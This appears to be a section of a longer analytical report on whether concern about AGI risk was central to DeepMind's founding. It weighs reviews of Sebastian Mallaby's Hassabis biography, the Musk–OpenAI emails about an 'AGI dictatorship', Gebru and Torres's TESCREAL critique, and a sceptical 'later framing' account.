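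The LessWrong reviewer sees another ambition that none of the four accounts quite covers. Hassabis identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* whom the military trains to lead humanity against an alien species. Someone who sees himself as Ender expects to witness a critical encounter between two kinds of intelligence and wants to play the decisive part. This ambition is closer to the safety-first account than pure curiosity is, but its appeal may lie more in being the hero than in averting the danger. The reviewer thinks Hassabis put science ahead of this role when he gave up so much control to Google.

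### Doubts about a close biographer

Mallaby's publishers advertise the "unprecedented access" behind his book. Reviewers agree he got unusually close to Hassabis, and several think this made him less impartial. *Book review*, on the blog Digitopoly, praises an "intimate, immediate portrayal". The Wire's reviewers admire the research but find Mallaby's admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy". Datta thinks Mallaby struggles to stay neutral about the ethics of how companies use AI. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* points out that most of the interviews seem to take place in a cosy pub near Hassabis's family home, a setting that makes Hassabis look grounded compared with Musk and Altman.

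Suleyman is the person best placed to contradict Hassabis, so it matters whether Mallaby treats him fairly. The Wire's reviewers think Mallaby had already made up his mind against Suleyman, whose account of leaving DeepMind differs sharply from the book's. Datta, however, finds Mallaby sympathetic to Suleyman, and the LessWrong reviewer came away with a much higher opinion of Suleyman. The charge of bias is therefore doubtful, and the dispute over Suleyman's departure is also weak evidence about DeepMind's founding in 2010.

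Mallaby reports things that Hassabis would probably have preferred to leave out. The Wire mentions Mallaby's account of how Hassabis eased Suleyman out under cover of a misconduct investigation when a plain conversation might have been enough. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) picks out Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of his employees. If Suleyman is right, it weakens every part of the founding story that depends on Hassabis's word, including his claim that science came first.

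In *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles (2026) praises the "unrivalled insight" into Hassabis in Mallaby's book, but says that Mallaby has "wholeheartedly swallowed" the idea that AI will change everything. An author who takes AGI for granted is less likely to ask whether the founders were fooling themselves. But this should not bias him towards either fear or curiosity as the founders' motive, since both assume that AGI is possible.

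The need for drama is more likely to have affected Mallaby's account of safety. His publisher describes Hassabis as a man who seeks "scientific enlightenment" and is haunted by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atom bomb. That story is more dramatic if Hassabis understood the danger before he began. Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, accepts this portrait in full, writing that among AI's pioneers Hassabis has thought "most deeply and unflinchingly" about its promise and its dangers. Gray was reviewing Mallaby's book, so his agreement is not independent support for it.

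### What Musk and OpenAI feared

Hassabis's rivals thought he was part of the danger. Their view became public when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI led to the release of years of private emails. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection on LessWrong, includes one from February 2016 in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

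The better-known phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders of OpenAI, who used it in a September 2017 email to Musk, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* attributes the wording to them. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, she saw "a very low probability of a good future" otherwise. Musk doubted that he could. In December 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

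These people were writing in private, so they probably meant what they wrote, but they also had much to gain from believing it. Musk had tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2014. In his 2016 email, he was answering a question from Brockman about salaries, and he argued that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire people who might otherwise go to DeepMind. According to a timeline from OpenAI (2024), he said in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged into Tesla, his car company.

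Musk also wanted the kind of power he feared Hassabis would have. OpenAI says that in 2017 he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. OpenAI was fighting him in court when it published this, but messages from the time support it. Zilis reported that he insisted on a stake of 50 to 60 per cent. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes Sutskever and Brockman telling Musk he had shown that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. They mentioned Hassabis only to argue that it made no sense to guard against one possible dictator by creating another.

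The rivals' fear had some basis, because Musk had owned shares in DeepMind and heard its plans at the safety meeting. If Hassabis told him that one team should build AGI without competitors, Musk could fairly conclude that Hassabis expected to lead it. A singleton that prevents a reckless race also leaves no one to check the people in charge of it. Mallaby and Musk may therefore be describing the same plan, though Mallaby focuses on the race it would prevent and Musk on the power it would create.

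Other parts of Musk's case were much weaker. He called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. DeepMind also proposed a board of nine on which the founders' side would have had only three votes, which is hard to explain if Hassabis wanted to rule alone.

When the emails came out, Nando de Freitas, a researcher who reported to Hassabis, replied, "We were simply scientists," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). He called most of their claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" and accused Musk of abusing DeepMind's openness. He was defending himself and his former colleagues, and because he joined only after the sale to Google, he can't testify about the founding any more than Musk can. Still, he answered a charge about power by talking about science and good works, and did not mention safety.

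The emails also show how the safety-first argument can spread. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" got there first. Legg had reasoned similarly in 2008, when he wanted a careful group to beat the careless ones. By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, so Legg's company was among those Altman wanted someone else to beat.

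### Critics who accept the link

The most sweeping criticism of the AGI companies' origins comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the quest for AGI grew out of several overlapping movements, including transhumanism, the rationalism of Yudkowsky's followers, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also hoped to produce superior beings.

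Gebru and Torres think that the fear of extinction and the hope of utopia come from the same tradition, and that both make AGI seem more important than anything else. In their view, money and attention then go to an imagined future machine, while companies underpay the workers who label their data and use biased systems on people who can't refuse them. Several facts about DeepMind's early history fit this argument. A transhumanist group hosted Legg's 2009 talk, the founders met Thiel through the Singularity Institute, and Tallinn invested later. Gebru and Torres do not deny that people in these circles sincerely feared AGI.

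Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can show that a machine meant to do practically anything is safe. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because someone has specified its purpose and the conditions in which it must work, but a machine this general has no such specification. Legg's own test of intelligence illustrates the difficulty, since he could not briefly state which environments he was sampling from. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems with a defined purpose. If they are right, the founders' concern for safety conflicted with their main aim from the start.

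The history of the movements is less useful for explaining why each founder acted. Legg belonged to these movements, but Hassabis and Suleyman came to AGI by other routes. Taking money from people in the movements doesn't show that the founders shared their philosophy. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which makes a similar attack on Silicon Valley as a whole.

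The Critic's reviewer accepts the link too. He writes that superintelligence was a fringe concern until Thiel, Musk, Larry Page and the rationalist movement paid to bring it into the mainstream, and that Hassabis used this network to fund his start-up. He goes further than Gebru and Torres by wondering whether AGI is a deception that Hassabis himself doesn't believe in. That is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's fundraising in 2010, when almost every investor turned him down because of AGI. If he had been cynical, he could have raised money much more easily for another games company.

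The One Percent Rule's *Demis Hassabis and The Infinity Machine* accepts that Hassabis was driven by genuine scientific curiosity, but questions why one man's "private appetite for knowledge" should decide what happens to everybody. It cites a story in Mallaby's book about Geoffrey Hinton, who admitted that he kept working on AI despite his fears because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". On this view, it hardly matters whether Hassabis worried about AGI in 2010, because he never sought the public's consent.

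Other critics share Legg's belief that AGI is dangerous, but think that people who held this belief made things worse. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that OpenAI's founders should not have hastened AI, even if it was coming anyway. Instead, they joined the race in order to steer it. Another writes that they greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition.

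Both comments are about OpenAI, but the argument also applies to DeepMind. DeepMind's progress and its sale to Google alarmed Musk and Altman, which led them to found OpenAI as a competitor, and the release of ChatGPT then drew other companies into the race. Mallaby is inclined to think a race would have happened anyway. The LessWrong reviewer of his book isn't convinced, and suspects that people cite competition with China to excuse a race they wanted for less noble reasons.

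This criticism depends on the founders having been sincerely worried about AGI risk. If they weren't, writers on AI safety would have no special reason to feel betrayed, and nobody could cite DeepMind as a warning about what happens when people who fear AGI try to build it.

### Was safety a later framing?

Of the four accounts, only the later-framing account casts doubt on the founders' honesty about safety. It also explains why Hassabis said so little in public about danger before 2014, which the other accounts do not easily explain. Its strongest version consists of five claims.

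The sceptical argument starts from the claim that the founders rarely mentioned AGI risk in their early years. This is true of Hassabis's surviving public statements and of DeepMind's slogan, but not of Legg, who gave a stark estimate of the risk of extinction in 2011. Because Legg was speaking as a scientist and not for DeepMind, a sceptic can still say that the company itself was silent.

The account holds only if the founders came to talk more about danger. Hassabis clearly did, going from saying almost nothing about it in 2010 to warning of extinction in 2023, while Legg grew calmer.

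This explanation also requires that the founders had something to gain. By 2023 they did, because governments wanted advice from careful experts. Before the sale to Google, a gain is harder to find, since an interest in safety put recruits off more than it attracted them. That had begun to change by December 2015, when OpenAI opened. That day, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's staff were not worried about DeepMind's offers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. From then on, DeepMind was competing for researchers with a laboratory that promoted itself as ethical, so it had a practical reason to talk about its own ethics.

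The sceptic also has to show that this gain explains the change better than the alternatives do. Hassabis might have talked more about danger because AI was becoming more powerful, because people had stopped ridiculing the idea, or because interviewers kept asking. The secrecy of the Review Agreement and Project Mario also counts against reputation as a motive, because a secret promise cannot improve a company's image, but it does not rule out a wish for more control over Google.

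Finally, this explanation holds only if the founders had little or no concern about the risk from AGI in 2010. Legg's writings show that this wasn't true of him, but there is too little evidence to decide about Hassabis and Suleyman.

A narrower version of the account is more plausible. Perhaps the concern was real, but writers later attributed it to Hassabis instead of Legg. Software Engineering Daily, for example, credits Hassabis with the founding belief in safety, but the dated evidence for such a belief in 2010 comes from Legg. This could have happened without anyone lying, because Hassabis is famous, Legg avoids publicity, and a book about one man tends to credit him with the ideas of the people around him.

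### Facts and the word "central"

A document or a witness could settle some of these disagreements, such as the one over what the founders told investors about danger. The Review Agreement would show how much power the Ethics Board had, and minutes of the talks with Google would show whether Hassabis wanted oversight as much as Suleyman did.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had all the documents, because people mean different things when they call safety central. Some mean that it was a reason for founding DeepMind, and others that it was part of how the company was run from the start. Mallaby's "baked in" is a claim of the second kind, so it can be true even if Hassabis would have started DeepMind without any fear of AGI.

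Critics often apply a stricter test and ask which aim gave way when two conflicted. The Wire's reviewers and Mallaby agree that Hassabis knew AI was dangerous and built it anyway. Accounts differ on how much his worry counts, given that it never stopped the work. Mallaby thinks his awareness of the danger sets him apart from other builders of AI, while The One Percent Rule concludes that the pull of discovery was stronger than caution.
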